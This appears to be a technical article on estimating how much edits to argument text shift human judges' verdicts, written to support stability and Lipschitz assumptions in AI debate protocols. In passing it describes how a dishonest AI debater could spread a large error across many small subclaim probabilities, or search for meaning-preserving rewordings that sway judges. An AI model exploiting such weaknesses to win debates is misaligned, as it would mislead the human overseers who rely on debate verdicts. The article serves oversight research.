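# Statistical models relating the size of an argument edit to shifts in human judges' verdicts

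## Why debate research needs to know how far verdicts move

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer, a human judge reads the arguments and decides who is right, and that decision becomes the reward that trains both systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They reasoned that a debater can point the judge to the one weak step in an opponent's long argument, so the judge only has to understand that step.

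A *verdict* is a judge's yes-or-no decision on a claim after reading an argument or a debate. Judges can disagree about the same text, and one judge may decide differently a week later, so researchers work with the *verdict probability*, the chance of a yes on one version of an argument. An *edit* is a specified change to the original text, and the *shift* is the verdict probability for the edited version minus that for the original. If 70 of 100 judges accept a claim after reading the original argument, and 66 of 100 accept it after reading a version with one word replaced by a synonym, the estimated shift is −0.04. A statistical model of judges' sensitivity relates such shifts to *edit size*, the distance between the two texts under a stated measure.

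The need for such models comes from debate theory. Several debate protocols (rules for who says what and how the judge decides) have proofs that honest debaters do well under them. These proofs assume that the outcome of a debate does not depend on small changes in the answers that feed into it.

### The judge as an oracle

The proofs use an oracle, a device from computer science that takes a question and returns an answer without showing how it was reached. In debate theory, the oracle represents human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the oracle's answers as random, so each question has some probability of a yes, which is the same quantity as the verdict probability.

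Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A written plan tells an AI system to collect studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that step requires a question to the oracle. One debater carries out the plan and states, for each such question, how likely a human is to say yes. The other may stop at any step and dispute the stated probability. If the first debater says there is a 3/4 chance that a human will see a flaw, and the other disputes this, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

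A dishonest debater can misstate every probability in a long plan by an amount too small for the raters to detect, and these misstatements may add up. In the worst case, 500 steps that are each off by 0.001 move the final result by 0.5. The proof needs an assumption that rules out this accumulation.

### The Lipschitz condition

Write p(z) for the probability that the judge answers yes to question z. Write F(x, p) for the probability that the whole computation ends in yes on input x when the judge answers with those probabilities, and let p′ be any other set of answer probabilities. In the definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the computation is *K-Lipschitz* at p if, for every p′,

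sup over x of |F(x, p) − F(x, p′)| < K · sup over z of |p(z) − p′(z)|.

"Sup" is short for supremum, which for practical purposes means the largest value. In words, if we replace the judge with another whose answer probabilities differ by at most some amount, the probability of the final outcome changes by less than K times that amount.

K depends on how the plan combines its answers. Suppose a plan asks ten questions and needs a yes to all of them. If every yes is certain, the outcome is certain too. If the probability of each yes drops to 0.96, the outcome probability drops to 0.96 to the tenth power, about 0.66, which is more than eight times the change in any single answer. In a plan that takes a majority vote over eleven such questions, the same drop lowers the outcome probability by only about two in a million. But a majority vote is much more sensitive when the judge is evenly split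 on all eleven questions, where a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 on each raises the outcome probability from 0.50 to about 0.61. Because K also depends on the judge's starting probabilities, the definition fixes K at a particular judge.

K never has to be much larger than the number of questions, because each question gives the two judges one more chance to disagree. For a long plan, that limit is too high to be useful. The number of human judgements in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol grows with K squared, so the protocol yields real savings only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the plan's running time. The theorem's guarantees for an honest debater, whether defending a true answer or attacking a false one, both depend on the Lipschitz assumption.

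### Stability in prover-estimator debate

A practical drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debaters must write out the complete argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a later protocol that lets them break a claim into subclaims and pursue only one branch. It was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. A prover, Alice, supplies the subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to assign a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and the process repeats until a human judge settles the last subclaim.

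The corresponding assumption is *(ε, ρ)-stability*, where ε lies between 0 and 1/2 and ρ between 0 and 1. Let p be one set of probabilities for the subclaims, each conditional on the answers before it, and let q be another set that differs from p by less than ε at every point. Write G(p) for the probability that the parent claim comes out true under p. The decomposition is stable at p if every such q satisfies

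|G(p) − G(q)| < ρε.

Because ρ is below 1, this condition requires changes to shrink, whereas a K-Lipschitz computation may amplify them by up to a known factor. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2 and applies the condition around the correct answers. For example, if ε = 0.1, Bob can lower the probabilities of three true subclaims from 1 to just above 0.9. If the parent claim needs all three subclaims, its probability can fall to about 0.73, a change of 0.27 when the definition allows only 0.05. If the parent claim needs any two of the three, its probability stays above 0.97 and the decomposition satisfies the definition.

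Without stability, a dishonest Bob can hide a large error by spreading it across many small ones. If a true claim rests on ten true subclaims, all of them necessary, and Bob has rated the claim at 0.48, he can rate each subclaim at 0.93. These ratings are consistent, since 0.93 to the tenth power is about 0.48. Alice can then only attack a subclaim rating that is off by 0.07.

That failure hurts an honest Alice, so the theorem needs stability for *completeness*, the guarantee that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win. *Soundness*, which limits how much a dishonest prover can gain on average against a well-chosen estimator, holds without stability. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful before it makes it unsafe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write that the protocol returns no answer on unstable questions,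 which does little harm unless they make up a large share of the important ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make judgements stable by replacing each one with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, but safety then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol does not check. The same phrase could appear throughout the evidence and sway the judge each time. The votes would then be correlated, and adding more of them would help less than the theorem implies.

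More recently, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recast stability in terms of *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from query complexity that is high when someone could overturn a conclusion by making each supporting answer only slightly less reliable. It equals 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the answers are yes, and n for a claim that needs all n of its supporting answers. In the paper's protocol, the debater Alice loses immediately if the fractional block sensitivity of her decomposition exceeds an agreed limit.

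### From an edited text to a changed outcome

All of these conditions limit how much a whole computation's output can change when the probabilities or answers inside it change. None of them involves the distance between texts. Even with a proof that a plan is 3-Lipschitz, a researcher wouldn't know whether replacing "flawed" with "seriously flawed" moves the judge's verdict by 0.001 or by 0.3.

An experiment on edits supplies that other ingredient. The Lipschitz definition compares two judges on the same question, while an experiment compares the same judges on two versions of a question. To connect the two, let e(z) be the edited version of question z, and set p′(z) = p(e(z)). A judge who reads the edited texts can then be treated mathematically as a second judge who reads the originals. The largest difference between p and p′ is the largest absolute shift that the edits produce.

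Suppose that rewording moves no answer probability by more than 0.04, and that K is 3. The outcome probability then moves by less than 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. The theory requires a computation to end in yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. After the rewording, those limits become roughly 0.55 and 0.45, so the right outcome is still more likely than the wrong one, but the guaranteed gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.09. If the largest shift were 0.06, the outcome probability could move by almost 0.18, and the probability of yes could fall below one half even when yes is the right answer.

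Under the stability condition with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, the parent claim's probability moves by less than 0.05 if every subclaim probability changes by less than 0.1. This limit is the same whether the largest change was 0.04 or 0.09; a tighter one would require proof of stability at a smaller ε. Bob assigns these probabilities for most of the debate, since the human judge enters only at the bottom. A shift measured on human judges therefore applies directly to that last layer, but applies to the layers above only to the extent that Bob's probabilities track what people would say.

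Bounding the change in the outcome requires both K and the judge's largest shift. If a judge never shifts by more than 0.005 but K = 100, the limit on the outcome is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. The largest shift is also hard to measure, because the definition takes it over all questions and an experiment only samples some of them. An average over the sampled questions will be smaller than this maximum, and bounding the judge's sensitivity from a sample is itself a statistical problem.

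A large shift after a small edit can be the right response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with laws and contracts in which misplaced commas cost companies and governments millions, and a judge who reacts strongly to such a comma is reading well. A large shift is worrying when it follows a *meaning-preserving edit*, one that independent readers agree leaves the claim and its support unchanged. Debaters write much of what the judge reads, so a debater who can find meaning-preserving edits that shift verdicts can gain votes without improving the argument.

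### How strict the published constants are

The constants in the 2023 protocol show why the theorem cannot be used to set a target for how small shifts must be for its guarantee to hold. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up. When the second debater disputes a stated probability, the verifier collects r = 192 · d² · log 100 judgements and rejects the probability if it differs from the observed share by 1/(4d) or more.

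With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, about 0.0017. If the logarithm is natural, settling one disputed step takes r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million judgements. With K = 3, the tolerance shrinks to 1/1800 and the number of judgements rises to about 179 million. In the caffeine example with K = 1, the debater who said 3/4 wins only if the share of raters who see a flaw is between 0.7483 and 0.7517.

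The tolerance is this narrow because the proof allows the final outcome to change by only 1/150. At K = 1, it splits the tolerance at each step equally between the honest debater's estimation error and the verifier's, 1/1200 each, and requires the verifier to stay within that limit with probability at least 49/50. The figure of 20 million is partly due to a loose inequality in the proof. For a probability near one half, the normal approximation gives about 1.9 million for the same accuracy, which is still far more than anyone will collect on a single question. Even a generous experiment with 2,000 verdicts on one text has a standard error of about 0.011, nearly seven times the tolerance.

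A shift of 0.04 is 24 times as large as 1/600. An honest debater who perfectly predicted how raters respond to one wording would almost certainly fail the check if the raters saw another wording that shifted their responses by 0.04. Taken literally, the protocol would require everyone to use exactly the same text.

Taking it literally would be a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, using constants that differ from the printed ones, and they advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean version. The theorem shows that smaller shifts and a smaller K both help, and that the number of human judgements needed rises with the square of K. How much shift a working debate system can tolerate has to be worked out for that system, from its margin and the way it combines answers.

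### A request for experiments

The people who developed these protocols acknowledge that evidence is missing. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their argument relies on an ideal process in which human judges would examine every branch of every argument, which would be far too expensive to carry out. Debate training can reach only a slightly perturbed version of that process, so they also need to show that small perturbations do not change its results. They did not know how to support this claim and left its evidence box blank. They also list whether stability is a real problem as an open empirical question.

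The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since asked for experiments on this point. *Cognitive Science*, a page on human supervision in the research agenda for its Alignment Project, proposes studies with human subjects on "the effects of small perturbations on scalable oversight protocols in practice". Scalable oversight refers to methods, including debate, that help people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. The agenda lists the effects of small perturbations among new questions on which the institute knew of no prior work. The page is undated, so relevant studies may have appeared since.

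The agenda describes stability more loosely than the theorems do, saying that small changes in inputs should not produce drastically different outputs. "Inputs" could mean the words on the judge's screen or the probabilities inside the computation, so an experimenter has to choose which to change. Editing the words and recording the verdicts measures the judge, while measuring the protocol requires changing the answers to the subclaims and tracing the effect on the final outcome.

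## Choosing the quantity to estimate

Researchers can summarize how far an edit moves judges' yes-or-no verdicts in several ways, and on the same data one summary can be zero while another is large. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state the target of an analysis, the *estimand*, precisely and without reference to any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, a researcher's notebook that follows their advice, lists what an estimand needs: a hypothetical intervention, a quantity for each unit, and a target population. In a debate experiment, the intervention is an edit, the quantity is the shift it produces, and the population consists of arguments, edits and judges.

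### Notation

Let i index the arguments, v the versions of each argument (with v = 0 for the original), j the judges, and r the occasions on which one judge sees one version. The verdict y(i, v, j, r) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each version has an edit size d(i, v), which is zero for the original. A *null edit* also has size zero, because the judge sees the identical text again, and it counts as another occasion r.

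Write p(i, v, j) for the chance that judge j says yes to version v of argument i, and p(i, v) for the average of that chance over the population of judges. The shift for an edit is then

Δ(i, v) = p(i, v) − p(i, 0).

These are true probabilities. An experiment only estimates them, and noise in the estimates inflates several of the quantities below unless the analyst corrects for it.

As an example, take six edits with these true shifts, each made to a different argument:

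| Edit | Words changed (d) | Shift (Δ) | Slope (Δ/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.04 | +0.040 |
| B | 2 | −0.02 | −0.010 |
| C | 4 | +0.08 | +0.020 |
| D | 5 | −0.10 | −0.020 |
| E | 8 | −0.04 | −0.005 |
| F | 10 | +0.10 | +0.010 |

### Six candidates

With N edits, and sums running over all of them, the candidates are:

- The mean signed shift, (1/N) Σ Δ. Do the edits push verdicts towards yes or towards no on average? In the example it is +0.01.
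- The mean absolute shift, (1/N) Σ |Δ|. How far does an edit typically move the verdict probability, in either direction? Here, 0.063.
- The root-mean-square shift, √((1/N) Σ Δ²). This answers the same question but gives large shifts more weight. Here, 0.071.
- The slope, Δ/d. How much does the verdict probability move for each word changed? The absolute slopes in the example average 0.0175.
- The share of edits with |Δ| > t, for some tolerance t. How often does an edit move the verdict further than the application can stand? With t = 0.055, the answer is three edits in six.
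- The largest slope, max |Δ|/d. What is the smallest number L that works as a sensitivity bound for these edits? Here, 0.04 per word.

The tolerance has to come from the application. The 0.055 used here is roughly the largest shift the 3-Lipschitz plan discussed earlier can tolerate.

The largest slope belongs to edit A, whose shift is within that tolerance. A bound of 0.04 per word would allow a shift of 0.40 for a ten-word edit, four times the shift edit F produced. For a fixed set of edits, the largest absolute shift (0.10) is therefore the more informative worst case, and it is also the input to the Lipschitz condition. The largest slope is useful for setting a limit that covers edits of many sizes. Both quantities are hard to estimate from a sample.

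The mean absolute and root-mean-square shifts are close in this example, but they can differ substantially. If one edit in ten moves the verdict by 0.40 and the other nine don't move it, the mean absolute shift is 0.04 and the root-mean-square shift is 0.126.

The square of the root-mean-square shift equals the square of the mean signed shift plus the variance of the shifts. In the example, 0.071² is 0.01² + 0.07², so the shifts have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Meta-analysts call this standard deviation of true effects *tau*. Tau is in the same units as the effect, so readers can compare the two directly. Only about a quarter of the meta-analyses in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* reported tau or its square.

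### When opposite shifts cancel

Suppose half the edits of a given size raise the verdict probability by 10 points and the other half lower it by 10. The mean signed shift is zero, while the mean absolute and root-mean-square shifts are both 10 points. Someone who read only the signed mean would wrongly conclude that the edits had no effect on the judges.

Edits to real text can shift scores in opposite directions, and these shifts can cancel when averaged. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and scored the results with a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Some names raised the average score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Within a single comment, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring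 name averaged more than 0.10. These scores came from software, but shifts in human verdicts can cancel in the same way.

The case for ignoring the sign of a verdict shift is clearest for neutral rewordings. Researchers don't choose synonym swaps to favour either verdict, so the signed mean will tend to be near zero however sensitive the judges are.

The signed mean suits edits designed to push verdicts in one direction, for example by adding "as every specialist agrees" to arguments for a claim. Suppose 30 such edits each raise the probability of a yes verdict by 0.06 and 10 others each lower it by 0.02. The signed mean is 0.04. The mean absolute shift is 0.05, because taking absolute values turns the drops into gains. If some edits were meant to produce a no, the analyst should reverse the sign of their shifts before averaging.

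Researchers can also report upward and downward shifts separately, since a single signed mean mixes the two. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) does this for software that grades essays. When the share of altered text rose from 5% to 25%, the average downward shift grew by 34% and the average upward shift by 47%.

It is also useful to report the share of effects above a threshold alongside the mean. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* compares two bodies of evidence by their mean effect, the percentage of effects that are positive, and the percentage above 0.2 standard deviations, because means alone can exaggerate or hide a difference when effects vary a lot. *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations* applies a threshold in both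 directions and assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.07 put about 26% of edits above +0.055 and 18% below −0.055. The normal assumption matters most in the tails, where a debater would look for a useful edit.

### Averaging slopes

"The average slope" is ambiguous. de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers*, study treatments such as fuel taxes, which change by different amounts in different places. They distinguish an average that gives every slope equal weight from one that weights each slope by the size of the change. For absolute shifts, these are

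(1/N) Σ (|Δ|/d) and Σ |Δ| / Σ d.

The six edits give two averages, 0.0175 and 0.0127 per word. They differ because the smallest edit has the steepest slope, and they would be equal only if slope and size were uncorrelated.

The weighted average describes the edits the researcher made. Multiplying it by their mean size of five words gives the mean absolute shift, 0.063. De Chaisemartin and colleagues use the equal-weight average to predict the effect of other changes. This prediction is correct if the effect is proportional to the size of the change, and is an upper or lower bound if the effect curves consistently in one direction.

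Very small edits make the equal-weight average unstable. If an estimated shift is off by 0.03, the slope is off by 0.03 for a one-word edit but by 0.003 for a ten-word edit. The problem can be worse when edit size is measured as the distance between embeddings (numerical representations of texts), because that distance can be arbitrarily close to zero, while a word count cannot fall below one. When de Chaisemartin and colleagues estimated both averages on data about American petrol taxes, the standard errors of the equal-weight average were nearly three times as large as those of the other average.

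A least-squares line through the origin gives large edits even more influence, because it weights each edit's slope by the square of the edit's size. For the six edits, the resulting slope is 0.0106 per word. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) describes a similar pattern in ordinary regression slopes, where large groups and widely separated doses have the most influence. Papers that report a slope should therefore state how it was weighted.

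Some analysts avoid estimating slopes by dividing edits into "small" and "large". *Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (2021) lists the usual objections to splitting a continuous dose this way: bias, lost efficiency and doubt about which intervention the comparison represents. It also cites recent work defending the practice.

### Probability or log-odds

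Statisticians usually model yes-or-no outcomes in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An increase of 0.4 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 0.099 but raises a probability of 0.95 by only 0.016, so the same coefficient can represent effects on probability that differ by a factor of six.

Claims about stability should be stated in probabilities, because the debate theorems are. The Lipschitz condition and stability both compare probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the definition of stability in the July 2026 version of their paper, after three of them found that the old one had caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected condition, *ρ-stability*, replaces conditional probabilities with marginal ones, meaning each subclaim's chance of a yes without conditioning on the other answers. It requires that, for every ε, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability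 at most ε, the parent claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Under the new definition, ρ can exceed 1, and it is 4 for the two-thirds majority vote mentioned earlier. Suppose judges always answer the subclaims of such a vote correctly before any edits, and edits lower their chance of answering each one correctly by at most 0.04. The parent claim then comes out wrong with probability at most 0.16. Halving the largest shift halves this limit, which was not true under the old condition with its fixed ε. The new definition also makes experiments easier, because experimenters can measure a marginal probability directly by showing judges one subclaim on its own.

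Whether an effect looks uniform also depends on the scale. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild and at moderate risk. It lowered the risk by 0.006 in the mild-risk group and by 0.080 in the moderate-risk group. Similarly, an edit with the same log-odds effect on every argument will produce different shifts in probability, depending on where each argument starts. Prabhakaran and colleagues found something similar in their classifier, whose scores moved less on comments that were more toxic to begin with (a correlation of −0.48). A researcher could make judges look stable just by choosing arguments that almost everyone accepts, so the starting probabilities should be reported with the shifts.

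Log-odds have some advantage when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If the probability of a yes rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the shift is only 0.009, but the probability of a no falls by a factor of ten. In a plan that needs a hundred yeses, this raises the outcome probability from 0.37 to 0.90. The Lipschitz condition accounts for this through K, which would have to be about 60 or more for such a plan.

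### One judge or a randomly drawn judge

p(i, v, j) is the probability for a particular judge j, and p(i, v) is the probability for a judge drawn at random. The distinction makes little difference for signed shifts because the average of individual differences always equals the difference between the population averages, as *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains.

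The average absolute shift among judges can be larger than the shift in their overall acceptance rate. Suppose every judge accepts an argument with probability 0.60, and an edit raises that probability to 0.70 for half of them and lowers it to 0.50 for the other half. A randomly drawn judge still accepts with probability 0.60, so Δ, the change in that probability, is zero, although each judge has shifted by 0.10.

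An edit can change a population's log-odds of acceptance by less than it changes each judge's, even when every judge's log-odds shift by the same amount. If two equal groups of judges accept the original with probabilities 0.10 and 0.90, and an edit adds 0.4 to everyone's log-odds, their probabilities become 0.142 and 0.931. The average rises from 0.500 to 0.536, a change of only 0.15 in log-odds. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that this population figure approaches zero as the starting probabilities move apart. In an invented example from Colnet and colleagues, a drug has an odds ratio of 0.167 in women and 0.166 in men, but 0.26 in the two groups together. Two studies can therefore report different log-odds effects without contradicting each other if one describes individual judges and the other a population.

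The quantity to estimate depends on how the debate system uses human judges. The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues relies on the share of raters who agree, which is the probability that a randomly drawn judge agrees. If one expert decides every question in a debate, that expert's own shifts matter, because other people's opposite shifts won't cancel them.

### Stating the population

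Each of these quantities is defined only for a specified set of arguments, edits and judges. For example, Prabhakaran and colleagues inserted the same names into four sets of comments and scored them with the same sentiment classifier. The average gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.42 for comments on public figures' Facebook posts and between 0.36 and 0.38 for the other three sets.

How edits are chosen matters at least as much. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines sensitivity as an average over a stated distribution of rewordings. The worst case is an upper bound on that average, and the two are equal when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst rewording. A debater who searches for the most effective wording comes close to this case, so an average over random paraphrases will understate how much such a debater can shift verdicts.

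A study should also state how it weights edits when averaging their shifts. Suppose one argument has 50 edits, each with an absolute shift of 0.02, and five other arguments have five edits each, all with absolute shifts of 0.10. The mean absolute shift is 0.047 if every edit has equal weight and 0.087 if every argument has equal weight.

A complete definition of the quantity might start with the root-mean-square shift in the probability that a randomly drawn hospital nurse accepts a claim, taken over meaning-preserving edits of one to ten words. It would also state that a named language model wrote the edits from a fixed prompt and that each of 60 arguments sampled from published treatment guidelines gets equal weight.

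If a study reports its population of judges, readers can sometimes adapt the result to a different population. For example, if the mean signed shift is 0.06 for lay judges and 0.02 for experts, it is 0.052 in an experiment with 80% lay judges and 0.028 in a system with 80% experts. Colnet and colleagues show that differences in probability can be reweighted like this, provided each group reacts the same way in both settings. The absolute shift of a randomly drawn judge cannot, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel when groups are combined.

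| Purpose | Quantity to report |
|---|---|
| Test whether edits built to favour one side succeed | Mean signed shift, in the intended direction |
| Describe the effect of neutral rewordings | Root-mean-square or mean absolute shift |
| Compare or predict effects across edit sizes | Slope, with its weighting |
| Check verdicts against a known margin | Share of edits beyond the tolerance |
| Supply the input to a Lipschitz guarantee | Largest absolute shift |
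| Set a limit that covers edits of many sizes | Largest slope |

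## Separating real shifts from trial-to-trial noise

A shift is a difference between two probabilities, but an experiment records only yes-or-no verdicts. Judges also change some of their verdicts when the text stays the same, and this *trial-to-trial noise* is easy to mistake for an effect of the edit. In a post on human error, researchers at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explain that a debate protocol can overcome random noise by consulting the judge often enough, but can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions. If a rewording shifts the verdict probability, collecting more verdicts on the reworded text only measures the shifted probability more precisely.

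### Why counting changed verdicts misleads

The share of verdicts that change after an edit can mislead as a measure of its effect, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose a judge accepts the original with probability 0.70. Two independent verdicts on it differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 2p(1 − p) in general. If an edit raises the acceptance probability to 0.75, a verdict on the original and one on the edited version differ with probability 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40, which is lower than the 0.42 expected with no edit.

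Subtracting the rate for null edits on the original doesn't solve the problem, because here it gives −0.02. The difference equals (q − p)(1 − 2p), where q is the verdict probability for the edited version, so at p = 0.5 it is zero whatever the edit does. For example, an edit that raises acceptance from 0.50 to 0.90 changes 50% of verdicts, the same share as a null edit.

### The disagreement identity

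The correction requires null edits on both versions. The three disagreement rates are

- across versions: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- within the original: 2p(1 − p)
- within the edited version: 2q(1 − q).

The average of the two within-version rates is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the rate across versions leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)², the squared shift.

In the example, null edits change verdicts at a rate of 0.42 on the original and 0.375 on the edited version, an average of 0.3975. The rate across versions is 0.4000, which is higher by 0.0025, the square of the 0.05 difference in verdict probability. Geneticists compare two populations the same way, using the frequency of a gene variant instead of the verdict probability. *The Difference in the Proportions of Deleterious Variations within and between Populations* sets out the same between-population and within-population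 terms.

The identity gives the size of a shift but not its direction, which must come from the signed difference. Squared shifts are also much smaller than the sampling error. With 1,000 pairs of verdicts, a disagreement rate of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.015, six times the 0.0025 that the analyst wants to detect. The correction is therefore most useful for averages over many edits, where random errors tend to cancel but the bias from ignoring noise would remain.

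### Correcting for a limited number of verdicts

Most experiments collect a batch of verdicts on each version instead of matched pairs. Let p̂ be the observed share of yes verdicts among n verdicts on the original, and q̂ the share among m verdicts on the edited version. The squared observed difference is too large on average, because each share also varies by chance. Mary-Huard and Balding (2023), in *Fast and accurate joint inference of coancestry parameters for populations and/or individuals*, use the corrected form for gene frequencies:

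(p̂ − q̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) − q̂(1 − q̂)/(m − 1).

The chance variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, but p is unknown. On average, p̂(1 − p̂) is smaller than p(1 − p) by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias exactly. The same formula results from comparing every verdict on the original with every verdict on the edited version, then subtracting the average disagreement among pairs within each version. The formula requires at least two verdicts per version.

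In the example from the start, 70 of 100 judges accept the original and 66 of another 100 accept a version with one synonym. Subtracting the two corrections, 0.0021 and 0.0023, from the squared difference of 0.0016 gives an estimate of −0.0028. The true squared difference cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of a small one must sometimes fall below zero, or its average would be too high. *Evidence of Recent Intricate Adaptation in Human Populations* reports many negative estimates from this kind of correction, especially for stretches of the genome with little data. Analysts should keep the negative values when they average over edits, since replacing them with zeros brings the bias back.

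The bias is large in experiments of ordinary size. With 20 verdicts per version, p = 0.5 and an edit that has no effect, the observed shares still differ by 0.125 on average, more than twice the tolerance of 0.055 used earlier. If a researcher tests 60 such edits, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows a difference of 0.40 or more.

Suppose each edit moves the verdict probability from 0.50 to either 0.57 or 0.43. With 20 verdicts per version, the root-mean-square observed difference is about 0.172, compared with 0.158 for edits that have no effect. The average squared difference is 0.0297, of which noise contributes 0.0248. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0049, and its square root is 0.07, the size of the true shift.

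The mean signed shift needs no such correction, because chance errors average out to zero. The mean absolute shift does need one, but no exact correction exists, because yes/no counts give unbiased estimators only for polynomials in p and q, and |p − q| isn't a polynomial. If the true shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute shift is about 0.80 times the root-mean-square shift. The analyst can then correct the mean squared shift, take its square root, and multiply by 0.80. For example, a corrected root-mean-square shift of 0.07 gives a mean absolute shift of about 0.056.

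Analysts who want to express the squared shift as a fraction of total disagreement should average the numerators and denominators separately over all edits, then divide. *Estimating and interpreting FST* recommends this for the equivalent ratio in genetics. In its comparison of European and Chinese samples, the ratio of averages was 0.106, while the average of ratios was 0.072.

### What each design can identify

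With only one verdict per judge per argument, we cannot distinguish a judge's stable reaction to the argument from noise. Suppose that in one population, half the judges always accept an argument and the other half always reject it. In another, every judge is undecided and accepts with probability 0.5 on each reading. If each judge gives one verdict, half the verdicts in both populations are yes, and two different judges disagree half the time. Asking the same judges again distinguishes the populations, because decided judges never change their verdicts and undecided judges change them half the time.

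Analysts can still estimate the shift for a randomly drawn judge. If every verdict comes from a different judge, the correction covers both the differences between judges and the variation in each judge's own verdicts. It fails when five judges each give four verdicts on a version and the analyst counts 20 independent verdicts. If each judge always gives the same verdict on that version, the 20 verdicts carry no more information than five, and the true chance variance is nearly five times what the formula subtracts on average.

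The researcher can gain precision by having the same judges read both versions. Suppose 62 of 100 judges accept both, 26 reject both, 8 change from yes to no, and 4 change from no to yes. The original again gets 70 yes verdicts and the edited version 66. The correction is now the variance of the judges' individual changes (−1, 0 or +1) divided by the number of judges, which is 0.0012, compared with 0.0044 for two separate groups. The estimate of the squared shift rises from −0.0028 to 0.0004. Without null edits, the researcher still can't tell how many of the 12 changed verdicts would have changed anyway.

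Null edits also let researchers estimate how far individual judges shift. In the earlier example, an edit moves half the judges from 0.60 to 0.70 and the other half from 0.60 to 0.50. When the same judge gives both verdicts, disagreement is 0.48 across versions and averages 0.47 within versions. The difference, 0.01, is the square of each judge's 0.10 shift. When two different judges give the verdicts, disagreement is 0.48 both across and within versions, so the difference is zero, because the average shift across judges is zero.

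Each judge only has to do two readings for this comparison. The researcher can randomly assign judges to read the original twice, the edited version twice, or each version once. Comparing the three groups gives the average squared shift of individual judges, but it doesn't identify which judges shifted.

| Design | What it identifies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups read the two versions, one verdict each | Shift for a randomly drawn judge | How consistent each judge is |
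| The same judges read both versions once | The same shift, usually with less error | Whether a changed verdict is noise |
| Three groups, two readings each, with null edits on both versions | Average squared shift of individual judges | Which judges shifted |
| Each judge reads each version several times | Each judge's own shift | How far memory affected the repeats |

A null edit can also test the analysis. The researcher treats the second presentation of the identical text as an edited version and runs the full analysis on it. The corrected squared shift should average about zero over many arguments. If it doesn't, the verdicts are probably not independent, or judges changed between readings.

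### Memory and drift between readings

A judge who remembers an argument may repeat the earlier verdict without judging again. If this happens with probability m, disagreement on null edits falls from 2p(1 − p) to (1 − m) · 2p(1 − p). If the judge is equally likely to repeat the verdict on edited text, disagreement across versions falls by the same factor, and the correction gives (1 − m)(p − q)². With m = 0.2, a shift of 0.05 would appear as 0.045, a tolerable error.

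The error is much larger if judges recognise an exact repeat but read the edited version as new. With p = 0.7, m = 0.2 and an edit that has no effect, disagreement is 0.42 across versions but only 0.336 on null edits, and the difference of 0.084 looks like a shift of 0.29. Even if judges repeat themselves from memory on 20% of exact repeats and 15% of edited ones, the apparent shift is still 0.14. Judges are also less likely to recognise a text the more it has changed, so the false shift can grow with edit size and look just like a real effect of edit size on verdicts.

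Judges may also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient as they gain practice. Suppose every verdict probability rises by 0.05 between the first reading and the second, and the edit adds another 0.05. If judges always read the original first, the disagreement correction gives 0.005, twice the true squared shift. If half the judges read the edited version first, the drift cancels exactly, provided it is the same for both versions.

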